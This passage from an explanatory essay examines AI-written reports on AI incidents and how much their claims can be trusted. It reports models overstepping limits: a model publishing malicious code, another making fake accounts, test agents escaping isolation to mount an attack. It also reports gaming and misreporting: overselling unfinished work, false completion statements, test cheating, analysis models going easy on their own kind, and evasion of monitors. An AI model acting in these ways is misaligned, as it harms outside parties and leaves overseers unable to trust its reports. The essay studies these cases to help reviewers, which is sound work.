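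This is the best evidence against the July account, because the model's behaviour stayed the same when its professed belief changed. But another replay gives the account some support. When Anthropic added a line stating explicitly that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulated service, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Whether the host was real or simulated evidently made some difference to what the model did, though it took an explicit statement to produce that difference.

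Part of the explanation may be that Mythos 5 was simply continuing what it was already doing. The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. A report that explains the model's behaviour by a belief could therefore overstate how much it deliberated.

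Replays also have limits. The edited clues and simulated responses are imperfect copies of the original environment. The model also continues from a transcript partway through a run, in which it has already misbehaved, and this may make further misbehaviour more likely.

### Looking inside the model

Finally, Anthropic examined the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a descriptive paragraph. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word.

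The autoencoder and the template lens both gave faint hints of unstated doubt. The autoencoder produced a "this is real" signal for 44 (19%) of 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated, although the surrounding text did not express any doubt. The template lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about the simulation, against 8.2% in comparable text.

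These tools are not reliable lie detectors, because the autoencoder can make things up and the template lens produces only scores for single words. The autoencoder sometimes described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the tool may have been describing only that text. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive on their own, and trusts chain of thought and follow-up answers the most because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

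That ranking is questionable when the dispute is about whether to trust the model's words. The replays should count for more in such disputes, despite their flaws, because they compare what the model does under different conditions.

### The institute's own investigation

AISI's incident is a separate test of the same idea. AISI deliberately gave its exercises internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real developer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas".

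*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether that label explained the attack. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary so that the model can keep working. Just before the model submitted its code, the researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or questioned it.

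After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 edits it still attacked in every sample. Even when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Anthropic's single explicit line had worked better, perhaps because it appeared in the most recent output rather than in the middle of a long summary.

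Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the developer was simulated. In one case, it inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones. They conclude that it was probably engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning".

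The one-sidedness is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. The developer was real, so even a careless argument for that conclusion would tend to cite something true and be harder to classify as clearly invalid. The study also relies heavily on the models' reasoning and answers, and acknowledges that it is unclear how to verify either.

Outside confirmation is still missing. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents.

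### Reading intent into a mistake

A writer who distrusts "it believed" can easily make the opposite error and imply that the model intended to escape. Anthropic reported no deliberate attempt by its Claude models to escape their testing environment, which had open access to the internet. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out", and Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, wrote that they "managed to escape". Those words fit the Hugging Face incident better, since OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out of their test environment.

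In the invented log, the commit message describes the deletion as the removal of stale rows. A writer can report this, but the log doesn't show that the agent "disguised" the deletion, because an agent that sincerely believed the rows were stale would have written the same message.

Some intentions are much easier to establish. Mythos 5 took more than a thousand actions to get from its plan to a published package, and tried another route each time one failed. A report can therefore safely say that the model was trying to publish a malicious package. It can't safely say that the model was trying to harm a real security company, because according to Anthropic the model did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

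It can be clear from the record that a model tried to deceive someone, even when it is unclear what the model believed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), after a human reviewer objected to the code in the AISI incident, the model called the problem an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again. The model was evidently trying to mislead the reviewer, but it might still have believed the reviewer was a character in the exercise.

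Calling reasoning "motivated" is itself a claim about intent. Anthropic used the term "motivated reasoning" in August but wrote "biased reasoning" in September, which is easier to defend because it describes a pattern in the output without claiming a motive. Some explanations involve no motive. For example, many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

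It is just as easy to read too much into good behaviour. According to the July account, the internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten further actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. In 100 simulated scenarios that AISI built, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders in 60% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to such improvements, but AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised a test of their alignment and behaved accordingly.

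### What would justify a statement about belief

A reviewer can assess a claim about what a model believed without settling what it means for a model to hold a belief, which Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about. If a belief explains an action, the agent should act differently without that belief. For example, if an agent deleted rows because it mistook the production database for staging, it should have stopped once it learned it was in production.

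Opus 4.7 passed a test of this kind. In replays it acted against the real company about 69% of the time, counting even visits to public pages. The rate barely changed, to 67%, when a registration record showed that the company was an established business. It fell to 23% with a banner stating that access was not permitted, and to zero with a firmer note from the operator. Since the behaviour depended on evidence about permission much more than on evidence that the company was real, "The model acted as though it was authorised" is a fair summary, although the model had hardly considered the question and had no good grounds for the assumption.

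The evidence for Mythos 5 supports some statements better than others:

| Statement about Mythos 5 | Evidence needed | Is it there? |
|---|---|---|
| It published a malicious package | A record from outside the model | Yes |
| It wrote that the internet was simulated | A passage in the transcript | Yes, repeatedly |
| It was trying to get the package published | Actions that work around obstacles to one result | Yes |
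| It acted because it believed in the simulation | Behaviour that changes with the evidence | Mixed: clues made little difference, an explicit statement did |
| It knew that it was attacking real systems | Recognition that lasts, and no better explanation for its denials | No |

A report can stay within the evidence by attributing the words to the model: "In its reasoning, the model described the registry as simulated." It should also include any conflicting passage, such as action 81, so that the quotation isn't selective.

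Few companies could repeat Anthropic's experiments, but the head of engineering could ask for a modest version. An engineer would restore a copy of the database in an isolated environment, clearly label it "production", and rerun the agent several times from just before event 6. If the agent usually stops, that gives some support to the theory that it mistook production for staging, but if it still deletes the rows, the theory explains very little. Until somebody runs that test, the accurate statement is that the log does not show whether the agent knew it had left staging.

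The decision about an agent's access may not have to wait until it is known whether the agent was sincerely confused. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says that it is in a simulation. By the same reasoning, an agent that deletes 340 rows without checking which database it is in is dangerous even if its confusion was sincere. Sincerity matters more for choosing a fix, because a clearer label will protect the database only from an agent that would have stopped when it read one.

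## Whether the reporting model has a stake in the verdict

Suppose the company gives the log of ten events to a reporting model, which describes a successful repair with "a minor data issue, since largely resolved". The head of engineering then learns that the reporting model and the agent are the same model. A model with no stake in the verdict could have written the same description, so the wording doesn't confirm the obvious suspicion that the model was lenient about its own work.

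A slanted report can have at least four causes. One is random error, where the reporting model misreads the log or loses track of it. Another is a learned habit: if training rewarded work that looked successful, the model may make all work sound successful. A third is sympathy, which here means leniency towards the particular model it is reporting on, whether or not feelings are involved. The fourth is deliberate deception, where the model knows the accurate account but writes a misleading one.

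| Source | What it predicts | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Mistakes that change from run to run, whoever they help | Generate the report several times and compare |
| Learned habit | Work sounds complete and successful, whoever did it | Ask directly what is missing or wrong |
| Sympathy | Leniency towards some subjects and not others | Keep the transcript, change the reporting model |
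| Deception | Errors where they matter most and nobody is likely to look | Look for signs that the model had the right answer |

A careless report on a failure will tend to favour whoever caused it, because most of the material events count against them. This makes a count of which way the errors lean easy to misread. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 errors and 16 of them favour the agent. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt the agent, the probability of 16 or more favourable errors would be only about 0.6%. But in the invented log, three of the four material events count against the agent, so a writer who forgets one at random helps the agent three times out of four. At that rate, the probability of 16 or more favourable errors is about 41%.

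Deception is the hardest of the four to establish, because a model that set out to mislead could make its omissions look careless.

### GPT-5.6 Sol investigates GPT-5.6 Sol

In the summer of 2026, a model reported on itself on a large scale. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's test agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

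The three investigators could not query the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI gave them free credits for Sol, and Sol did most of the reading. In the most complete batch of transcripts, 122 of 1,196 came from Sol, so it was reporting on agents that ran on the same model about one time in ten, and on another OpenAI model the rest of the time.

Sol ran 12 searches through every transcript, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It listed the relevant entries, explained what was happening in each and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Further Sol agents, often directing sub-agents of their own, read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, then wrote up their conclusions and the most noteworthy anecdotes in well over a thousand pages. The investigators read many of the messages in the transcripts themselves, but Sol had usually picked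 out the parts they read. Sol could therefore introduce a slant when it selected, rated or summarised an entry.

One agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched all the transcripts for interesting phenomena, and many of its claims did not hold up when checked. METR expects that other errors remain. Its earlier Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026, rated agents' judgement and reliability well below those of human experts.

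None of these mistakes obviously helped the attackers' reputation, so random error explains them well enough. The invented differences could also come from a learned habit, because an agent comparing two datasets looks more useful if it finds a difference.

### The malicious pull request

Another error did favour the agent being reported on. One of the attacking agents used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, where the company keeps its own code. It described the change as "isolated diagnostics" and titled the pull request to match. The Sol agent that wrote up this episode did not clearly state that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive, and METR judged the write-up "substantially misleading".

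The investigators then had another analysis agent, running on the same model, review the episode. Its account was more lenient. It suggested that the first write-up might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the attacker's actions and, as far as the attacker knew, the repository owner might have approved them too. But the other agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code, and an agent using stolen credentials had little reason to think the owner had agreed.

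According to METR, Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This can be hard to distinguish from a correct reading. In another transcript, an attacker looked for a "less suspicious" way to load some code. An analysis agent argued that this was not very concerning because the attacker was worried about a software filter, not a person. The analysis agent may well have been right, since most of the evasion the investigators saw targeted automated checks.

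Sympathy could take two forms here. Sol might be lenient towards its own kind, or it might accept the viewpoint of any document it reads for long enough. An outside reader, such as a model from another company, could help separate them by rating the severity of the same transcripts:

own-model leniency = (outside rating − Sol's rating, for Sol transcripts) − (outside rating − Sol's rating, for the research model's transcripts)

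Suppose the outside reader gives both sets an average of 4.0 out of 5, while Sol gives 3.4 to its own transcripts and 3.6 to the research model's. Sol's average is then 0.6 below the outside reader's for its own transcripts and 0.4 below for the research model's, so own-model leniency is 0.2. The 0.4 that both sets share could come from adopting the writer's viewpoint, from leniency towards any OpenAI model or from a generally milder use of the scale. METR did not report such a comparison, so its evidence shows leniency but not which form it took.

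Mythos 5's viewpoint may have influenced the report, since its chain of thought had already persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors. A report on a human intruder would be a useful comparison. If Sol were just as forgiving towards a person who had left equally confident notes, kinship between models would explain little of its leniency.

### Deception, and the case for using Sol anyway

The investigators could not rule out that Sol lied to them. Agents running on Sol had already cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted, and METR worried that reading about collusion might make a model more inclined to collude. The investigators noticed no specific lie, but they were not confident they would have caught one.

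Some of the evidence is against a cover-up. Sol's searches identified hundreds of attackers and at least 96 transcripts with faked tool calls, although an early search for deception missed those transcripts. METR was also concerned that Sol might have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. A model that wanted to reassure its readers would have played down the attackers' abilities. Exaggeration is more likely from a model that took the attackers' excited messages at face value. Still, a model could be frank about most of an incident and deceptive about one part.

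The conclusion most open to bias is that the attackers only rarely tried to avoid detection by humans. It rests largely on Sol's summary of its own search, and a sympathetic or deceptive model would have reported the same thing. OpenAI's researchers had formed a similar impression, but OpenAI also had an interest in that answer. Other results left much less room for bias. For example, the investigators tested their reconstruction of event times by removing known timestamps one at a time and predicting each from the rest. The median error was about 12 seconds across about 139,000 tests.

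The investigators defend their use of AI by saying they could not have done the work without it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). Even if the transcripts averaged one million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than thirty working years to read them. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of credits. Better prompts improved the results somewhat, but METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It is also less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

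The defence justifies using AI agents but not relying on one model for every stage. A second model could have reread a sample, including passages that Sol had rated unimportant. That might have been hard to arrange because the transcripts were confidential and the investigators worked on OpenAI's premises.

### Training that rewards apparent success

Four months earlier, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had described AI models' habit of overselling their work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes his experience using models, mostly Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on long and difficult tasks. The models often left parts of a task undone, played down problems and presented the result as finished. Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes from how developers grade work during training.

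Suppose an agent has finished half of a task. The grader gives 0.5 points to an honest report of partial work, 1 point to a report that appears complete, and 0 points if it notices that the agent has hidden a gap. If the grader notices hidden gaps with probability d, hiding one earns 1 − d points on average, which is more than the honest report earns whenever d is below 0.5. In that case, training reinforces whatever wording gets past the grader, which can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

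When software can test the result, the chance of catching a false claim (d) is close to 1, and training favors honest reports. Few graders could check a summary of a thousand transcripts, so d would be low. This fits Greenblatt's experience that overselling is worst on work that is hard to check, but the explanation is a guess about the training, which Greenblatt did not observe.

Models often disclosed problems missing from their reports when asked directly. In one case, a model set up some new computers with a script that printed errors and failed, then reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt later asked about the machines, it said the script had failed. In another case, Greenblatt had a model merge the approaches from several parallel runs on the same problem and describe how they differed. The model didn't clearly flag that one approach was blatant cheating, but identified the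 cheating immediately when asked. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern at Tencent. A model trying to deceive would presumably continue when questioned, so truthful answers to follow-up questions suggest that the misleading reports came from habit.

Habit can be hard to distinguish from deception, however. Greenblatt reports never having seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Yet Greenblatt set up software that let a model stop only after it wrote a sentence confirming that the work was complete, and the model sometimes wrote the sentence when it was not. Greenblatt calls that statement "clearly a lie". The model may have treated the sentence as a password for ending the task, but a reviewer who relied on it would still be misled.

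The same habit can affect reports on other models. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Reviewers were also more likely to miss cheating if they weren't told what kind to look for, and a persuasive write-up could fool them even if they were. In the Hugging Face investigation, Sol's analysis agents often managed sub-agents and could have passed softened instructions to them, although nobody has shown that they did.

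Greenblatt's essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes one expert user's experience with unusually demanding work. It is not independent of the Hugging Face investigation, because Greenblatt also took part in that. An AI lab employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" criticised the essay's overall mood in a comment but did not dispute its particular claims.

Later results from other researchers fit the pattern. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that cost thousands of dollars, and their write-ups overstated the results. Neither model was describing another AI system, so sympathy for one can't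 explain the exaggeration.

Sol also has a record of cheating on tests. In June, METR (2026) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, though METR considered the measurement very uncertain. Cheating on a test is a different fault from slanting a report, but both make a result look better than it is.

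### Leniency towards a model's own work

Researchers have studied models' favoritism mainly by having them judge answers, including their own. A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to separate bias from quality, both for a model's own answers and for those of its family (related models from the same developer).

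In the experiment closest to incident reporting, *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated identical actions as safer and more correct when the actions were attributed to them than when the wording was neutral. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads. The bias was strongest when the model had just generated the action, and weaker when the action came from another model or a person. This is a direct warning about self-reports, such as the summary an agent writes at the end of a task, but it applies less directly to Sol, which read the transcripts of earlier runs.

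Hiding the author's name does not necessarily stop a model from favouring its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures this bias in medical answers as the difference between the rank a model gives its own answer and the average rank outside judges give it. If the model ranks its answer second and the outside judges rank it third on average, the bias is one place. Every judge favoured its own answers, including models whose answers rarely came first, and hiding the names removed only about 8% of the bias.

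A model might favor its own outputs because it prefers familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by comparing outputs that were similarly predictable to the judge. It measures self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means no bias. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on medical ones. Self-preference also grew with output length, which is a concern for anyone who has a model judge million-token transcripts.

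The results for related models are less consistent. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most judges favoured output from their own model or family more than six unrelated judges did. But *The Judge Is Not Impartial* could not establish whether the family effect it found went beyond each model's preference for itself. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and LLaMA models gave their smaller relatives win rates 3.80% and 2.63% higher than the other judges did, while Qwen's rate for its relatives was 2.78% lower. A reviewer can't assume that a model will favour its relatives, or predict from one family how another will behave.

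In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had chosen from a shared list. The choices differed between models but contained none of their own prose. Without labels, the judges showed no self-preference, and after adjustments for quality and severity they slightly favoured other models' selections. When the researchers labelled the selections, judges raised the scores of those marked as their own and lowered the scores of those marked as another model's, whether or not the label was true.

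The medical and story experiments may be compatible, because a medical answer keeps its author's style after the name is removed, while a selection from a fixed list has almost no style to recognise. If style explains the difference, a model should judge a bare log less leniently than a transcript full of the subject's reasoning. That would be a reason to have the model assess the actions before it reads the chain of thought, although none of these experiments tested incident reports.

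Using a reporting model from a different developer, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2, should reduce leniency towards a model's own output. It could also introduce the opposite bias, since Chae and colleagues' judges gave lower scores to work they took to be another model's. Hugging Face happened to avoid that effect because it did not know whose agents had attacked it when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse the log.

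### When the vendor has an interest

A company can also have a stake in a report that its product writes. Stanley (2026), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, makes this argument in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*. Axon sells Draft One, the drafting tool used by police in Fresno, as well as Taser weapons, body cameras, drones and licence-plate readers. It therefore has a commercial interest in how a police report describes what happened after an officer fired a Taser.

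Stanley's precedent involves reports written by police officers. Vigilant Solutions, which sold licence-plate readers, advised officers in a training slideshow to leave the equipment out of their reports if they could. The stated reason was that criminals might learn how to evade the readers. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now also sells an AI tool for police reports. Stanley points out that such a company could have its software omit the equipment instead of asking officers to.

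This is an argument about incentives, not a finding. Stanley doubts that any of these companies does this yet, and the slideshow shows only that one vendor wanted its product kept out of reports. Volkswagen's software, which detected emissions tests in order to cheat on them, shows that a company can hide self-serving behaviour in code, but it doesn't make it likely that Axon has done so.

The argument also applies to other vendors. Datadog drafts postmortems of outages in which its own alerts may have fired late, and OpenAI supplied the model that read transcripts of OpenAI's agents. There is no evidence that either company tuned its model to protect the company. If one did, the report would look much like one shaped by sympathy, but the bias would come from the company's instructions or training.

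A customer could test for a slant with pairs of cases that differ only in whose product failed. For Draft One, these might be staged recordings of the same arrest, with an Axon device failing in one and a competitor's in the other. If the drafts regularly described Axon's device more gently, the customer would have evidence of a slant without seeing Axon's instructions to the model. Keeping the AI's first draft, as California requires, would not be enough, because that draft can show what the officer changed but not what the software left out.

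## What a fluent report does to the reviewer

An AI-written report can sway a head of engineering by its wording, by arriving first, or by coming from a machine. Researchers have named each of these influences.

Persuasion is a change of judgement caused by a text's content and wording. The experiments on blame for Mrs Smith's fire measured the persuasive effect of wording. Anchoring is relying too heavily on the first information one receives. A reviewer who reads "99.4% recovered" before opening the log may start by assuming the incident was minor and adjust too little for what the log adds.

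Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice despite having contrary information, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A reviewer makes a commission error by accepting the report's "false alarm" after seeing the deletion in the log, and an omission error by never asking about the production password because the report doesn't mention it.

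All three can affect the same reader, since an AI-written report is usually fluent and is often the first thing a reviewer sees. An experiment can separate them by changing only the wording of the same facts, the order of the same documents, or the name of the author on the same text. The distinction matters because opening the log before the report should reduce anchoring but won't help a reviewer who trusts the machine over the log.

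### Summaries that changed readers' minds

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary emphasising benefits, one emphasising harms, or no summary. Both kinds of summary moved attitudes towards their position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries emphasising harms also shifted what people said they would do and which policies they supported, while those emphasising benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than the middle slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

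This is good evidence of persuasion and weaker evidence of anchoring. It can't establish automation bias, because nobody saw the same summary under a human author's name. In several of the comparisons, people who trusted AI more changed their judgments more, which suggests the source also had some influence.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, came closer to the case of a report and its log, because their readers saw both a summary and the kind of material it summarises. They asked 278 people to rate four Amazon products that they might buy for a friend. Participants gave one rating after the product description, another after either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third after seeing whichever they had not yet read. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing its judgements, so a glowing summary could accompany four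 damning reviews. They measured influence as movement in the direction of the source:

influence = (rating after − rating before) × tone

A source's influence is the change in a reader's rating multiplied by the source's tone, which is +1 if favourable and −1 if unfavourable. If a reader lowers a camera's rating from 4 to 2 after a negative summary, the summary's influence is (2 − 4) × (−1) = 2. On the five-point attitude scale, the summary's average influence in the fitted model was 0.89 when people read it before the reviews and 0.39 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had a similar influence whichever came first. When the two conflicted, readers moved more towards the reviews. They also consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary had sometimes influenced them more, so readers are poor judges of how much a summary has influenced them.

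This is partly reassuring for incident reports, because the log corresponds to the reviews, and readers who reached the reviews did correct a misleading summary. But four reviews take only a few minutes to read, and someone with 17,600 log entries may never reach the ones that contradict the report.

Tone also made a large difference. In the same model, a summary read first has an influence of about 1.5 points if it is negative and 0.3 if it is positive. A positive summary may have added little because the product descriptions had already given people a good impression. If the difference carries over to incidents, an alarming report would sway readers more than a reassuring one.

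### Deferring to a machine

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

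Those suggestions were categories on a scale, without any prose. According to the review, fluent and assured language plausibly makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. It is therefore too early to claim that a well-written report causes more automation bias than a clumsy one.

We have better reason to expect reviewers to defer to a report when the logs are long, because the report is then harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. Adding an explanation does not reliably help, and can increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

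The bias does not always appear in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which physicians received assessments written by a chatbot. A classifier could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of physicians who had received none, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The trial is evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence against milder deference, because a physician who would have reached the chatbot's conclusion anyway would write much the same notes with or without it. Physicians can also question and examine the patient, while the head of engineering can rely only on documents.

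### Google's analysts compare summaries

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 18 security analysts at Google who write and read incident summaries as part of their job. In the second half of 2024, they worked with 50 of the company's past incidents, such as phishing attacks and malware infections. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received each incident's investigation file without the final summary and wrote its own.

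Analysts read the file, then compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the model's in 83 (39%). Kramer and colleagues sorted the reasons the analysts gave:

| Reason | Against the model's summary | In favour of the model's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Factual accuracy | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
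| Concision | 35 (17%) | 23 (11%) |
| Readability | 5 (2%) | 29 (14%) |

The model's summaries were readable, and analysts praised them for including relevant detail more often than they criticised them for omitting it. The model was weaker on accuracy, and in one case wrote that the project owner was working to improve security, which the file did not mention. The analysts could catch this because they had the file open. A reader with only the summary would have noticed the clear prose and extra detail, but not the invention. The counts include only the reasons analysts chose to mention, so they may miss some errors.

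The analysts then produced 142 new summaries, 75 of them by editing a draft from the model. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could easily be chance in a sample of this size. Analysts found editing easier for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. They changed a median of 27% of the text, but in about a quarter of cases they changed less than 1%. The edited summaries stayed about as long as the drafts, with a median of 345 characters, compared with 264 for the original human summaries. The drafts may have anchored the analysts, or the analysts may have thought the extra detail was worth keeping.

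Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the original in 17 and rated the two as equal in 17. This is good evidence that a person and a model together can produce a good summary, but it doesn't establish that the model's draft made the summaries better. Analysts wrote the originals during real work, perhaps in a hurry, whereas the edited versions came from a study that gave participants written criteria for a good summary. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch under the same conditions.

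The model is several generations old, so its error rate is a poor estimate of current models' error rates. The way people edit a draft has probably changed less.

### Engineers who look for faults with AI summaries

Engineers who diagnose failures use summaries differently, because they still have to find the cause themselves. Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Lessons*, observed eight engineers at Volvo Cars as they investigated five real test failures with logs of up to 727 megabytes. For each failure, one engineer had GPT-4o summaries of the logs and another worked without them.

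The engineers rated their workload on several scales from 0 to 100. Those with summaries reported more effort (a median of 65, against 30) and a slightly higher overall workload (63 against 58.5), but less frustration (20 against 30). Both groups gave their own performance a median of 70. With so few sessions, any of these differences could be due to chance. The engineers with summaries also had extra work, because the researchers asked them to read each summary and comment on its quality.

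Most engineers read the summary near the start and did not go back to it. Some worried it could mislead a novice. One said the tool treated normal behaviour as a fault, a mistake an experienced engineer would recognise but a newcomer might not. Yet the engineers generally saw little risk in using it. One called it "a win-win", because a good summary saves time and the engineer can still search the log as before if the summary is bad.

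That assumes an engineer can discard a bad summary without any lasting effect. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026) showed reports that GPT-5.4 had written about two real test failures to six practitioners at Westermo, a Swedish company that tests its network devices every night. Each report gave a likely cause, the supporting log entries and suggested next steps. The practitioners warned that a plausible but wrong cause could keep directing an investigation even after they had put the report aside. If a report describes something as normal, one of them said, "you might not even think about looking there".

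People who know the work described anchoring here, but their descriptions don't measure it. Jansson and colleagues also had no independently established cause for either failure, so the practitioners could only rate how correct the reports seemed to them.

The practitioners valued the evidence most consistently. The quoted log entries gave them somewhere to start, even when they rejected the diagnosis. They found the model's stated confidence hard to interpret and wanted direct links from the report to the log. A report can therefore be useful to a reader who doesn't believe its conclusion, as long as they can interpret the log entries.

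### More confidence without more accuracy

If evidence is the most useful part of a report, presenting it better should help reviewers catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the last study, participants judged whether the agent's answers to research questions were correct. They did this with the agent's ordinary record of actions and with a new layout that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the supporting text or screenshot.

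People found errors faster with the new layout, but accuracy barely changed, at 77.1% with the new layout and 72.9% with the ordinary record. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new layout and 3.64 with the ordinary record. One possible cause is the green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers based these on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as met still got a tick. Twelve people are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as a sign that the review worked.

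In the preceding study, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they had a list of requirements and assumptions, although the questions differed between the two. A postmortem with an orderly timeline may reassure readers in the same way, because each step can look sensible even if the agent carried one out in the wrong database.

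### The missing experiment

All this evidence comes from related tasks. The participants judged health topics, cameras, mammograms, ordinary security incidents, failed tests and web research. None had to decide what to do about an AI system based on an AI-written account of its misbehaviour. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich review studies of how people read agents' records, but these don't cover that decision either. They include interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking instead of full review, and a study in which four engineers paid less attention as a task went on. Both groups were supervising work rather than judging an incident.

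The findings may not apply to incident reviewers, who could defer to an AI either less or more than the radiologists did. A reviewer who knows that an agent has just deleted customer data may distrust anything an AI writes about the deletion, including accurate statements. Or the reviewer may defer more, because a long log is harder to check than a mammogram. The closest real case is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which even expert investigators were slow to notice one of their AI analysts' errors.

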